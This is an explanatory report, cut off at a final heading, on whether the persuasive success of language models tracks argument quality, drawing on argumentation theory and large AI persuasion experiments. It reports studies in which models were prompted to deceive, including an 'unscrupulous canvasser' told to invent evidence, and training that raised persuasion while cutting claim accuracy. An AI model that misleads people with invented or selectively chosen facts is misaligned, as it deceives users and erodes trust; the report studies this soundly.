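# Whether the persuasive success of language models tracks the quality of their arguments

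## What the question asks and how it can be measured

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems that generate text in products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A growing body of research tests whether a conversation with one can change what a person believes, and experiments show that it can. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) lists experiments in which LLMs weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, outdid human participants at convincing people of both true and false statements, and shifted political opinions as effectively as expert debaters. These results do not show whether the models persuade by giving people good reasons. If good arguments persuade much more often than bad ones, persuasive AI will tend to leave people better informed. If bad arguments work about as well, the outcome depends on what the model's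 operator wants people to think.

In this report, the persuader is whoever tries to change a view, usually a model, and the listener is the person (occasionally another model) whose view the researchers measure.

An invented case makes the question concrete. A town is deciding whether to close the streets outside its schools to cars at the start and end of the school day, and a resident asks a chatbot what it thinks. It might reply:

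> I would close them. The town tried this at twelve schools last year, and collisions near the gates fell from 31 to 19. At twelve similar schools with open streets, they fell from 30 to 28. Some traffic moved to neighboring roads, which had three more collisions than before, so the closures still helped, but less than it first looks.

Or it might reply:

> I would close them. At Hill Road School, collisions fell by 75 percent in a year once the cars were gone. Parents know the fear of a car pulling out from behind another. More than forty towns have already acted, and every month of delay leaves children at risk.

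Even if every factual statement in both replies is true, the Hill Road reply is misleading because Hill Road had the best result of the twelve schools. Collisions there fell from four to one, while collisions across all twelve fell by 39 percent. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. If persuasive success tracks the quality of arguments, the reply with the full figures should persuade listeners more than the Hill Road reply. If both persuade them equally, success does not track quality, at least for flaws of this kind.

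### What makes an argument good

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic*, many logicians who study everyday reasoning hold that a good argument must have premises that are acceptable, relevant (they give the conclusion at least some support) and sufficient (they give it enough support to warrant accepting it).

Scholars disagree about what "acceptable" should mean. Allen (2013) contrasts the philosopher Trudy Govier's criterion, that it must be reasonable for the person addressed to accept the premises, with the stricter view that the premises must be true. The difference matters for AI persuaders because a listener who cannot check a made-up statistic may reasonably accept it. An argument built on invented numbers could then meet Govier's criterion while failing the stricter one. Argument quality here therefore means how well an argument supports its conclusion,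 regardless of who finds it convincing. A good argument has true premises, relevant reasons, sufficient support and no misleading omissions.

The psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2020), in *Argument Quality in Real-World Argumentation*, describes a way to put a number on support. Take the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and divide it by the probability of seeing the same evidence if the claim is false:

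P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)

The further this ratio rises above 1, the more the evidence should raise a person's confidence in the claim. If the ratio is exactly 1, the evidence should not change their confidence at all. Hahn's example is the argument that a drug is safe because trials have found no side effects. If nobody has run a trial, the argument has no force, because nobody would have found side effects in a dangerous drug either. The Hill Road figure has a similar weakness. When numbers are this small, the school with the best result out of twelve may well show a steep fall even if closing streets does nothing. A fall in the total for all twelve schools, compared with twelve similar schools, would be less likely to happen by chance.

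Perceived quality is how strong listeners or raters say an argument is. It is easy to collect and worth knowing, but it cannot replace a measure of argument quality. Hahn points out that people's intuitions about strength differ, and that even if everyone agreed, this would show only what people find convincing, not what they ought to. There is also a practical problem, because a listener whom the Hill Road reply has just persuaded will probably call it a good argument.

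Much of the older research on persuasion used another standard, which made the question circular. O'Keefe describes the procedure in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*. Researchers showed draft messages to a test group whose members thought about them carefully. They labeled a message's arguments "strong" if it drew mostly favorable thoughts and "weak" if it drew mostly unfavorable ones. In the main experiment, strong arguments persuaded people more than weak ones when people paid attention. This result was to be expected, because the labels were already based on how favorably people responded when they thought carefully about the messages.

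O'Keefe thought the most plausible hypothesis was that the "strong" messages succeeded because their arguments were better, since they tended to have more relevant evidence and less self-interested sources. But the experiments could not establish this. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) later examines the "weak" arguments used in actual studies and finds that some described consequences irrelevant to the participants, while others described consequences the participants would not want. Arguments that describe unwanted consequences support the other side, so their failure to persuade is weak evidence about whether people can detect poor support.

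The obvious remedy is to write arguments whose quality differs by norms independent of persuasiveness and then test which ones persuade. According to *The impact of normative argument quality variations on claim acceptance* (2024), no study with American or British participants had yet varied argument quality this way and reported the effect. One difficulty, which O'Keefe acknowledges in *Persuasive Success And Normatively-Desirable Argumentative Conduct* (2002), is that scholars of argument do not share a single detailed set of norms. But O'Keefe argues that people can often agree that one argument is better than another while disagreeing about the theory, and that this is enough to start experimenting.

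### Truth, accuracy and reasoning can come apart

Studies of AI persuasion rarely grade whole arguments by the norms above. Researchers usually check something easier, such as whether the conclusion or the individual factual claims are true. Both checks are informative, but neither reliably shows whether an argument is good.

A persuader can defend a true conclusion with a bad argument. In one experiment by Jones and colleagues, a human adviser argued for the correct answer to a reasoning question, got the reasoning wrong, and persuaded the participant anyway. Scoring that conversation only by its conclusion would correctly show that the participant was persuaded of the truth, but would miss the faulty reasoning.

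Good reasoning can also lead to a false conclusion. Hahn gives the example of hearing a car's engine running and inferring that somebody is in the car, which is a good inference even though the car is occasionally empty.

An argument can be poor even when all its claims are accurate, as in the Hill Road reply, where a fact-checker would find nothing to correct. A good argument can also contain an error. If the fuller reply had put the number of schools in the trial at thirteen, that figure would have been wrong, but the case for closing the streets would hardly have changed.

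Fewer standards are available for judging arguments about moral questions. There is no established answer to whether eating meat is wrong, for example, and philosophers disagree about whether moral claims can be true or false at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in such cases people judge a premise by whether it is reasonable, so their judgment depends on what they consider reasonable. Logic and probability theory show what follows from a set of premises, as Hahn explains, but neither can establish that the premises are true.

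Researchers cannot score moral arguments by the truth of the conclusion. They can still check any factual claims and whether the stated reasons bear on the conclusion at all. Most policy questions have both factual and moral parts. For example, the case for closing a street depends on the factual question of how many collisions the closure would prevent and the moral question of how much inconvenience to drivers is worth accepting to prevent one.

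### The standard experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one basic design. The largest study to use it, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), included 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, 19 models and 707 political issues.

A participant in these studies first passed a short writing test, gave consent and answered background questions such as age and education. The software then picked a political issue at random. The participant rated three statements about that issue from 0 to 100 and explained the rating in a text box. The participant then exchanged messages with a model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversation lasted two to ten turns, with an average of seven turns over about nine minutes. Immediately afterwards, the participant rated the three statements again.

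The two ratings can differ even without persuasion, because people sometimes answer carelessly the first time or reconsider after writing out their reasons. Researchers therefore include a control group, whose members give ratings but have no persuasive conversation. Some control groups do something unrelated for a few minutes instead. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, some participants watched a nonpolitical video.

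Random assignment means that the groups should differ only by chance in age, politics, stubbornness and all other traits, including unmeasured ones. This protection weakens if people drop out of one group more than another. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants left Hackenburg and colleagues' studies after assignment, somewhat unevenly across conditions. The researchers therefore reran their analyses assuming that everyone who left had kept their original opinion, and the main results held.

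Most of the larger studies were also preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed a public, time-stamped record of their hypotheses and planned analyses before they saw the results. Preregistration stops researchers from trying twenty analyses and reporting only the one that worked. They can still explore the data, but readers can tell which results the researchers predicted and which they found by exploring.

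The main outcome is the persuasive effect, the average shift toward the persuader's side compared with a baseline or control group. Suppose 1,000 residents rate the statement "The town should close school streets to cars". Half of them, chosen at random, then talk to a model that argues for closing the streets.

| | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to the model | 48 | 60 |
| Control group | 48 | 50 |

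The persuasive effect is 60 − 50 = 10 points. The listeners' average rose by 12 points, but judging by the control group, 2 of those points would probably have come anyway. Ten points is realistic, since the average across the conditions that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was 9.4. An average effect of 10 points could mean that every listener moved by 10 points, or that a fifth of them moved by 50 and the rest not at all. It also doesn't measure whether the listeners' opinions are better informed at an average of 60 than at an average of 50.

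When questions have a known answer, researchers can measure persuasion by the answers people choose instead of by ratings. In the main experiment of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz, with two options per question and money for correct answers, while a human or a model tried to steer their answers by chat. The researchers measured compliance, the share of answers that matched the one the persuader was pushing. A control group took the quiz alone.

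### Comparisons that bear on the question

Researchers cannot tell from a persuasive effect alone whether good arguments caused it. To find out, they have to compare cases where something about the arguments differs, and they have done this in three ways.

One way to measure this is to have the same persuader argue for both true and false answers. The truth advantage is how much more often it succeeds when arguing for the true ones. Liu and colleagues randomly assigned each quiz question to truthful or deceptive persuasion, so every quiz taker with a persuader encountered both. People complied 88.6 percent of the time when Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer and 45.7 percent of the time when it argued for a wrong one.

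Most of this apparent 43-point truth advantage could come from people already knowing the right answer, as they often do. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of people answer correctly when alone. Truthful persuasion then raises the share of correct answers from 70 to 88.6 percent, a gain of 18.6 points. Deceptive persuasion raises the share of wrong answers from 30 to 45.7 percent, a gain of 15.7 points. The truth advantage is then only about 3 points. Without the control group's answers, a comparison of this kind shows little about the effect of persuasion.

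Even a properly measured truth advantage has several possible causes. The arguments for the true side may be better, and listeners may also resist a falsehood because of what they already know, however good the arguments for it are. Jones and colleagues found a truth advantage only among participants who were already very confident in their answer, which fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. They also observed that their advisers had trouble arguing coherently for some of the wrong answers, so a persuader may perform differently depending on which side it has to take.

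Another approach is to keep the conclusion fixed and change the reasons. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people moral dilemmas. In one, you have agreed to sell your uncle an old laptop for $200, and then find that you could get $300 for it online. An AI adviser recommended the selfish option. Some participants saw sensible reasons for it. Others saw only the recommendation, padded to a similar length with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. The rest were given the reason that laptops are known to become sentient and might feel underappreciated at the lower price.

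This is the most direct test of whether reasons matter, and it works for moral questions because it needs no correct answer. The version without reasons shows how far people will go along with a recommendation just because the adviser made it, which researchers call deference. Good reasons have an effect only if they persuade people more than deference alone does.

The comparison shows less when the bad reasons are obviously bad. Almost anyone can spot that a laptop has no feelings. People who reject that argument might still accept the Hill Road reply, because readers cannot see its flaw without the figures for the other eleven schools. A test of subtler flaws would need two replies that are equally fluent, confident and long, one of which leaves out something that matters.

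The remaining approach is to fact-check what persuaders say and test whether accuracy correlates with persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim in their conversations, 466,769 in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The two resulting measures are claim density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and claim accuracy, how high those claims score. The claims scored 77 on average, and 81 percent scored above 50, the researchers' threshold for calling a claim accurate.

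To check the scores, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to rate the accuracy of 198 of the messages. The human and machine scores had a correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation. This is good evidence that the method measures accuracy, although all 198 messages came from a single model.

Accuracy is only a proxy for argument quality because it measures only whether the premises are true. A claim can score 100 and still be irrelevant, and the score does not fall when a persuader leaves out relevant evidence. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an argument is good, while low accuracy is stronger evidence that it is bad, provided the argument relied at least partly on the false claims.

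A correlation between persuasiveness and accuracy doesn't show that one causes the other. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models and instructions that persuaded best also tended to produce less accurate claims. But an instruction to pack the conversation with facts could make the model more convincing and, separately, make it run out of well-supported facts and start getting things wrong. Because the researchers assigned the instructions at random, they can conclude that the instruction caused both changes. The random assignment alone doesn't show that the errors caused the persuasion, and the researchers note that their main results are consistent with the errors either contributing to persuasion or only accompanying it.

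## Why better arguments might win, and why they might not

The best-known case for expecting good arguments to win comes from John Stuart Mill, who argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society should not silence any opinion, however wrong it seems. The silenced opinion may be true, in which case people lose the chance to correct a mistake. Even if it is false, people who never hear a challenge to a true belief tend to forget the reasons for it. Mill thought people can correct their errors, but only if somebody shows them the relevant facts and arguments.

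Mill qualified his argument that open debate favors the truth. He thought people should hear the opposing case from those who believe it and can put it at its strongest. He expected debate to improve the opinions of calm bystanders more than those of committed partisans. He also rejected the idea that truth always defeats persecution, and claimed only that people will generally rediscover a true opinion sooner or later. His argument concerns a long public debate in which both sides speak. It gives much less reason to expect the truth to win in a nine-minute conversation with a persuader that argues for one side.

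In a more recent argument about the individual listener, *Why do humans reason?* (2011), the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber start from the fact that people depend on what others tell them. If listeners believed everything, liars would exploit them until listening did them more harm than good. Listeners therefore check how far they can trust a speaker and whether a claim fits what they already believe. A speaker can still persuade someone who doesn't simply trust them by starting from premises the listener accepts and showing that the conclusion follows. This only works if listeners can tell when a conclusion follows.

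Mercier and Sperber conclude that people reason mainly to persuade others and to judge others' attempts to persuade them. On this view, people look for reasons that support their own side, so they are poor critics of it. They are good judges of other people's reasons when they care about the answer.

Some of the evidence that better arguments can win comes from the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. In a typical version, four cards have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides read A, K, 4 and 7. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. About 10 percent of people get this right alone, but when participants worked in groups, 80 percent of answers were correct. Transcripts show that most participants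 changed their answer only after somebody had thoroughly convinced them it was wrong, so they were not just following whoever seemed cleverest.

The puzzle is a favorable case, though, because once somebody explains why the 7 matters, everyone else can check the explanation in their head. A resident who hears that collisions fell by 39 percent near twelve schools cannot check the claim just by thinking about it. Group members working on the puzzle could also object to one another. Mercier and Sperber note that when everyone in a discussion already agrees, people give each other more reasons for the shared view and nobody examines them critically.

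### Listeners who take shortcuts

Even listeners who could check an argument may not bother. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) proposes a theory of when people engage in "elaboration", or careful thinking about information relevant to the issue. The theory assumes that people want correct opinions but have too little time to scrutinize every message. People who are both motivated and able to think about a message take what the theory calls the central route, and their opinion depends on what they make of the arguments. People who are hurried, distracted or uninterested take the peripheral route, relying on cues such as the speaker's expertise or the number of arguments. The two routes are the ends of a scale, and a listener can be anywhere between them.

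Petty and Cacioppo give the example of an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. A teenager who doesn't smoke might briefly think better of the brand because twenty seems like a lot of reasons. An older smoker who worries about tar might read the reasons. A teenage smoker who cares about looking tough might ignore the list and judge the brand by the rugged scenery. In their theory, the scenery counts as an argument for this teenager, because an argument is any information that helps a person judge the merits as they see them. The theory therefore implies that even people who think carefully judge a message by what matters to them, which may not be how well its reasons support its conclusion.

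Counting arguments can be a reasonable shortcut. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, suggest that people may learn it from experience, if strong messages have usually been longer and more detailed than weak ones. They cite a 1984 experiment by Petty and Cacioppo in which people who seemed to be using shortcuts agreed more with nine arguments than with three. O'Keefe similarly argues that it is often rational to rely on experts, because nobody can study every issue.

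But a shortcut, such as counting arguments, only helps when the cue goes together with quality. A human advocate with a bad case may run out of things to say, so a long list of arguments is some evidence of a good case. A language model rarely runs out, so a long list is weaker evidence when a model wrote it. This is one reason to measure claim density separately from claim accuracy.

### A classic experiment

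Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the theory on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student listened to a recording that argued for making final-year students pass a comprehensive exam before they could graduate. The researchers varied three things independently, which gave eight versions of the experiment:

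- **Personal stakes.** Half the students read that the exam might begin the following year, when it could affect them. The rest read that it might begin in ten years.
- **Source.** The recording was supposedly based on a report by either a high school class or the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, under a Princeton professor.
- **Arguments.** The strong version offered statistics, such as rising test scores at universities that had adopted the exam. The weak version relied more on opinions and anecdotes, such as a friend of the author who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious job.

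Both versions had eight arguments and were the same length, so students could not tell them apart by counting. Higher scores below mean that students viewed the exam more favorably afterwards. A difference of 1 is roughly one standard deviation, a common measure of how much opinions vary.

| Start of exam | Arguments | Expert source | High school class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
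| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

When the exam might affect them, students who heard strong arguments scored about 1.1 higher on average than those who heard weak ones, while the source made a difference of only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, argument strength made a difference of about 0.3 and the source about 0.7. A control group of 18 students who heard no recording scored −0.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam that might affect them were reliably more favorable than the control group.

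### Whether the strong arguments were better

Petty and colleagues chose their strong and weak arguments by the circular procedure that O'Keefe criticizes. *Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* quotes O'Keefe comparing the resulting finding to the news that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." He points out that if strong arguments had failed to persuade attentive listeners, researchers would have blamed the choice of arguments instead of the theory. The experiment also found that the difference between the two messages mattered less when students had no stake in the issue, which was not true by definition. This result is evidence about when people think about arguments, but it doesn't show whether thinking helps them recognize good ones.

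*Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002) also tests whether the arguments labeled strong were better than those labeled weak. Two judges put a standard set of critical questions to 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's exam arguments, such as whether an effect might have another cause. The answers revealed a weakness 3 percent of the time for the strong arguments and 25 percent of the time for the weak ones. As O'Keefe had suspected, the strong arguments were better by a standard that did not depend on whether people found them persuasive.

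However, the two sets differed in more than one way. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, had already pointed out that "argument quality" in this research combined how likely a promised consequence was with how desirable it was. For instance, one of the weak arguments was that the exam would make students more anxious.

The 2002 study therefore kept the promised benefits the same and weakened only the support for them. Sixty students at a Dutch university read that an oral final exam would raise grades, improve teaching and lead to higher starting salaries. In the flawed version, the evidence on grades came from a university that had also replaced all its lectures with small-group teaching, which could explain the rise. A teacher vouched for the improvement in teaching, and the only evidence on salaries came from a hotel and catering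 school. The flawed version persuaded students about as well as the sound one, even when the exam might affect them.

The study had only 15 students in each of four groups, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The thoughts the students listed afterwards are more informative. Only two of the 302 mentioned the flaws, which is very few even allowing for the half of the students who read a version without them. *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, a follow-up by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, varied both features and found the same pattern. Texts that promised more desirable consequences persuaded people more, while better support for those consequences made no difference, whatever the personal stakes.

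Larger studies give the theory some support, but less than the early experiments suggested. They test a related prediction, that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. For *Many Labs 3* (2016), Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues repeated an early experiment on this prediction at many sites. The 2,365 participants found the strong arguments more compelling than the weak ones, but the difference was not reliably larger among people who enjoy thinking. The replication catalog run by FORRT, an organization for open research, lists the outcome as mixed in its entry on *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*. Luttrell, Petty and Xu then revised the procedure and did find the predicted pattern. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* reports that the revised procedure produced the pattern again with 1,219 participants in nine locations, though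 the effect was much smaller.

O'Keefe's criticism also affects part of Mercier and Sperber's case, since they cite one of Petty and Cacioppo's exam experiments as evidence that motivated people evaluate arguments accurately. They have other evidence that does not depend on those labels, including experiments in which people generally spotted and rejected fallacies. People probably notice some flaws in arguments much more readily than others. Missing or inadequate evidence seems to be hard to notice, at least when a text reads smoothly and nobody objects to it.

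### What a very able persuader changes

Petty and Cacioppo observe that experimenters can choose topics that have strong arguments, or make up the information they need. Outside the laboratory, a persuader may have only arguments that the audience can answer. This limit helps good cases win, because if the advocate for a bad case can think of only a few weak points, listeners have a fair chance of noticing.

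That limit constrains a highly skilled persuader less. Most policy questions have real considerations on both sides, so a persuader that knows a great deal can select enough to make a plausible case for either. A model told to oppose the school street closures could cite the three extra collisions on neighboring roads and omit the twelve fewer at the school gates. A listener who finds this convincing has learned that the model can make a good case, but not much about whether the closures work.

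False and misleading claims are also quicker to make than to check. A model can write in a second or two that collisions at Hill Road fell by 75 percent. To find out why that figure is misleading, a resident would need the records for all twelve schools and some comparable ones, which could take an afternoon. A persuader who invents a figure doesn't even have to find a real one, and the resident still has just as much work to do.

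Persuasive skill can also help good arguments. A sound case may fail because its advocate explains it badly, and a model can fix that by explaining it clearly and answering each objection. The link between quality and success weakens if skill helps bad cases more than good ones, which is plausible where good cases were already doing well and had less room to improve.

### How much a win should count

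Suppose two persuaders debate the school closures and the side in favor wins over the audience. How much this should raise an observer's confidence that the winning side had the better case depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the win if that side has the better case divided by the probability of the win if it does not. Hahn uses this ratio for evidence in general, and here the evidence is the debate result.

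If the better side wins with probability *p*, whichever side that is, then a side wins with probability *p* when its case is better and 1 − *p* when its case is worse. The likelihood ratio is therefore

*p* / (1 − *p*)

The observer multiplies their earlier odds by the likelihood ratio. Say they thought the odds were 1 to 4 that the side in favor had the better case, a 20 percent chance. With a ratio of 5.3, a win for that side raises the odds to 5.3 to 4, or about 57 percent. With a ratio of 1.5, it raises them only to 1.5 to 4, or about 27 percent.

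A simple model shows what *p* depends on. It is an illustration and does not come from data. Suppose the better side starts with a lead equal to the gap in argument quality. Everything else that affects the result, such as the speakers' skill and the audience's prior opinions, then adds a random amount that is equally likely to favor either side. If these random amounts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), then

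*p* = Φ(*d*)

Here *d* is the quality gap divided by the standard deviation of everything else, and Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given point.

| *d* | Chance that the better side wins | Likelihood ratio of a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 43 |

In the Wason task, *d* should be large, because one answer is right and anyone can follow the proof. It should also be larger when listeners have time and a reason to check, and when both sides have equally skilled advocates. Giving both sides the same model may help, since it removes most of the difference in skill. But *d* will be small when the two cases are nearly equal in quality, or when listeners decide mainly by party loyalty or trust in the speaker. It will also be small when listeners cannot see the flaws in the worse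 case, because only differences in quality that they notice can affect their decision. Measured success rates for true and false positions give a rough idea of how large the effect is in practice.

The model also assumes that the other influences favor neither side on average. If the side with the worse case usually has the more skillful persuader, or invents evidence while its opponent keeps to the facts, *p* can fall below 0.5. A win would then be evidence that the winner had the worse case.

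## Political trials that count and check the claims

Two large experiments on AI and political opinion, both published in December 2025, measured how much people's opinions changed and examined what the models had said. The larger, by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science*, included 42,357 different people across three studies, or 76,977 participants when repeat participation is counted. The researchers checked the models' claims and also varied how the models worked, so they could compare the changes that made a model more persuasive with those that made it more accurate.

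### What made the models more persuasive

The biggest gains came from prompts (the written instructions a model receives before a conversation) and from extra training. The software picked one of eight prompts at random. The plainest told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others told it to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, point out how many people already agreed, or listen at length before arguing. The information prompt worked best. It told the model to lead with strong evidence new to the listener, cite specific studies and build "a logical case rather than using emotional appeals". It moved listeners by 10.6 points on the 0–100 scale, against 8.3 for the plain prompt. Appealing to moral values and listening first both did worse than the plain prompt, although human canvassers might do better with these strategies than the models did.

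Hackenburg and colleagues tried two kinds of post-training, which is training a model receives after it has learned to predict text from a huge body of writing. In one, models learned to imitate 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first study, which made no reliable difference. In the other, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. The persuader drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of the open-source models, and it made a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points.

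The training that companies do themselves could matter more. Outside estimates put the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o at the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive, while a tenfold increase in the computation used for a model's initial training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Personalization had the smallest effect. The researchers gave some models the listener's starting opinion and reasons, and sometimes also their age, education and party. This added 0.4 points on average, and no version added more than 1 point.

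A 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36 to 42 percent of the original effect remained.

The small effect of personalization counts against the common worry that models persuade mainly by finding each person's weak spots. Listeners seem to respond more to what they hear about the issue. But the information prompt included instructions to give relevant evidence, clear explanations and answers to common misconceptions, as well as more facts. A model that follows those instructions well will often produce a better argument, not only a longer list of claims.

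### Counting the claims

GPT-4o was instructed to pick out the checkable claims, keep details such as the country and date so that each claim made sense by itself, and skip anything obvious. The two professional fact-checkers who rated a sample of messages for accuracy also counted the claims in them, and the average of their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87.

Prompts that produced more claims also tended to produce more persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the correlation at 0.77, although the data are compatible with anything from 0.09 to 0.99. On average, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Claim density accounted for 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect between all the experimental conditions, and for 75 percent among commercial models.

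These figures do not show that adding claims is what persuades people. The reward model raised the number of claims from open-source models by only 1.15 per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that would add about 0.35 points of persuasion, but the actual gain was 2.3 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as which claims the model chose or how it presented them.

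The table compares four commercial models from the final study, with results for the information prompt and for the other seven prompts combined. Some of the accuracy figures are approximate because they were calculated from reported differences between models.

| Model | Persuasive effect: other prompts | Persuasive effect: information prompt | Extra claims with information prompt | Accurate claims: other prompts | Accurate claims: information prompt |
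|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 | 10.4 | 8 | 89% | 84% |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 11.8 | 15.4 | 18 | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5 | 10.5 | 15.5 | 14 | 82% | 72% |
| Grok-3 | 9.0 | 11.8 | 22 | 73% | 45% |

With the information prompt, every model made more claims, persuaded people more and became less accurate. But the models that added the most claims did not have the largest gains in persuasion. Grok-3 added 22 claims and became 2.8 points more persuasive, while GPT-4.5 added 14 and became 5.0 points more persuasive.

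Listeners might use the number of claims as a shortcut, as people seem to have done in the older experiment with three and nine arguments. If they relied on that number alone, Grok-3 should have been the most persuasive model in the table. With the other seven prompts, Grok-3 made about ten more claims per conversation than the older GPT-4o, but it was not reliably more persuasive, and listeners did not rate it reliably higher on how much they felt they had learned. Something about the claims besides their number apparently matters to listeners, but the models differ in too many ways to show what it is.

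### How accuracy fell

The newer GPT-4o shows what the information prompt does to a conversation. The model made fewer than 10 claims on average with other prompts and more than 25 with the information prompt. Taking 10 and 25 as round numbers, and applying the accuracy rates in the table, gives roughly this:

| | Accurate claims | Inaccurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Other prompts | 8 | 2 |
| Information prompt | 15–16 | 9–10 |

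The listener hears about twice as many accurate claims, but more than four times as many inaccurate ones. About half of the added claims are wrong. This may be because a model states its best-supported facts first and then turns to weaker ones. It may also be because the model is prompted to give facts that the listener is unlikely to know, and obscure facts are easier to get wrong. They are also harder for a fact-checker to confirm, so some true claims may have scored low because the search failed.

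Post-training showed a similar pattern. The reward model made open-source models more persuasive but cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

To estimate the combined effect of these changes, Hackenburg and colleagues chose the combinations of model, prompt, training and personalization that their results suggested would persuade best. Conversations using those combinations moved listeners by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in the average condition. Among people who initially disagreed, the figures were 26.1 and 15.2. Those combinations averaged 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims in the average condition, of which 16 percent were inaccurate.

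Persuasion and accuracy can also increase together. When the researchers gave open-source models of different sizes the same basic post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Each tenfold increase in computation was associated with 1.8 more points of persuasion and a rise of about 5 percentage points in the share of accurate claims. Training models to imitate successful conversations also raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points, without reducing persuasion. Accuracy fell when a change made a model more persuasive without making it better informed.

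Accuracy scores also varied between studies for reasons that are hard to identify. About 70 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were accurate in the second study and about 81 percent in the third. The older GPT-4o's score rose by a similar amount. Comparisons within a study are therefore more reliable than comparisons between studies.

### Whether the false claims did the persuading

These experiments do not show that lies work as well as facts, though some readers took them that way. The subheading of Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes AIs as equally persuasive when telling the truth and when lying. In a comment for Science Media Centre Spain, an expert pointed out that neither of the December papers claims that inaccurate information is more persuasive, only that it tended to become more common as persuasion increased.

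In one test of deliberate falsehood, Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-source model, to act as an "unscrupulous canvasser" and make up evidence whenever this would persuade better than the truth. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than that of the same model with the ordinary information prompt. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the data largely rule out a gain from deception of more than about 0.3 points.

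But this was a weak test, because the prompt raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, or one more false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. Two groups of listeners who heard nearly the same number of false claims would probably end up with similar opinions, however persuasive false claims are. The result shows that telling this model to lie did not make it more persuasive, but it is little evidence about a model that lies often and well.

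The researchers also ran a regression across all their conditions to estimate the link between inaccurate claims and persuasion while holding the total number of claims fixed. In none of the studies were conditions with more inaccurate claims more persuasive than conditions with the same number of claims and fewer errors, as they should have been if falsehoods were especially persuasive. In the third study, which tested only commercial models, each additional accurate claim was associated with about 0.31 more points of persuasion, compared with about 0.01 for each additional inaccurate claim.

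In the second study, inaccurate claims also seemed to add less to persuasion than accurate ones, but the difference could have been chance. In one part of the first study, conditions with more inaccurate claims were much less persuasive, but that part included very small models that made many errors and probably argued badly in other ways. The same problem affects all these estimates to some degree, because nobody randomly assigned individual claims to be true or false. A model that gets its facts wrong may also be less fluent, relevant or responsive to the listener.

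The evidence is therefore more consistent with models running out of true claims when pushed to make more than with models persuading by lying. This is only partly reassuring, because the newer GPT-4o had one of the highest persuasive effects in the table even though more than a third of its claims were inaccurate. If the errors made it less persuasive, the loss was too small to cancel the gain from the information prompt. Listeners have little chance to check 25 claims in a nine-minute conversation, so they may have no way to tell which ones to discount.

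### Voters in three countries

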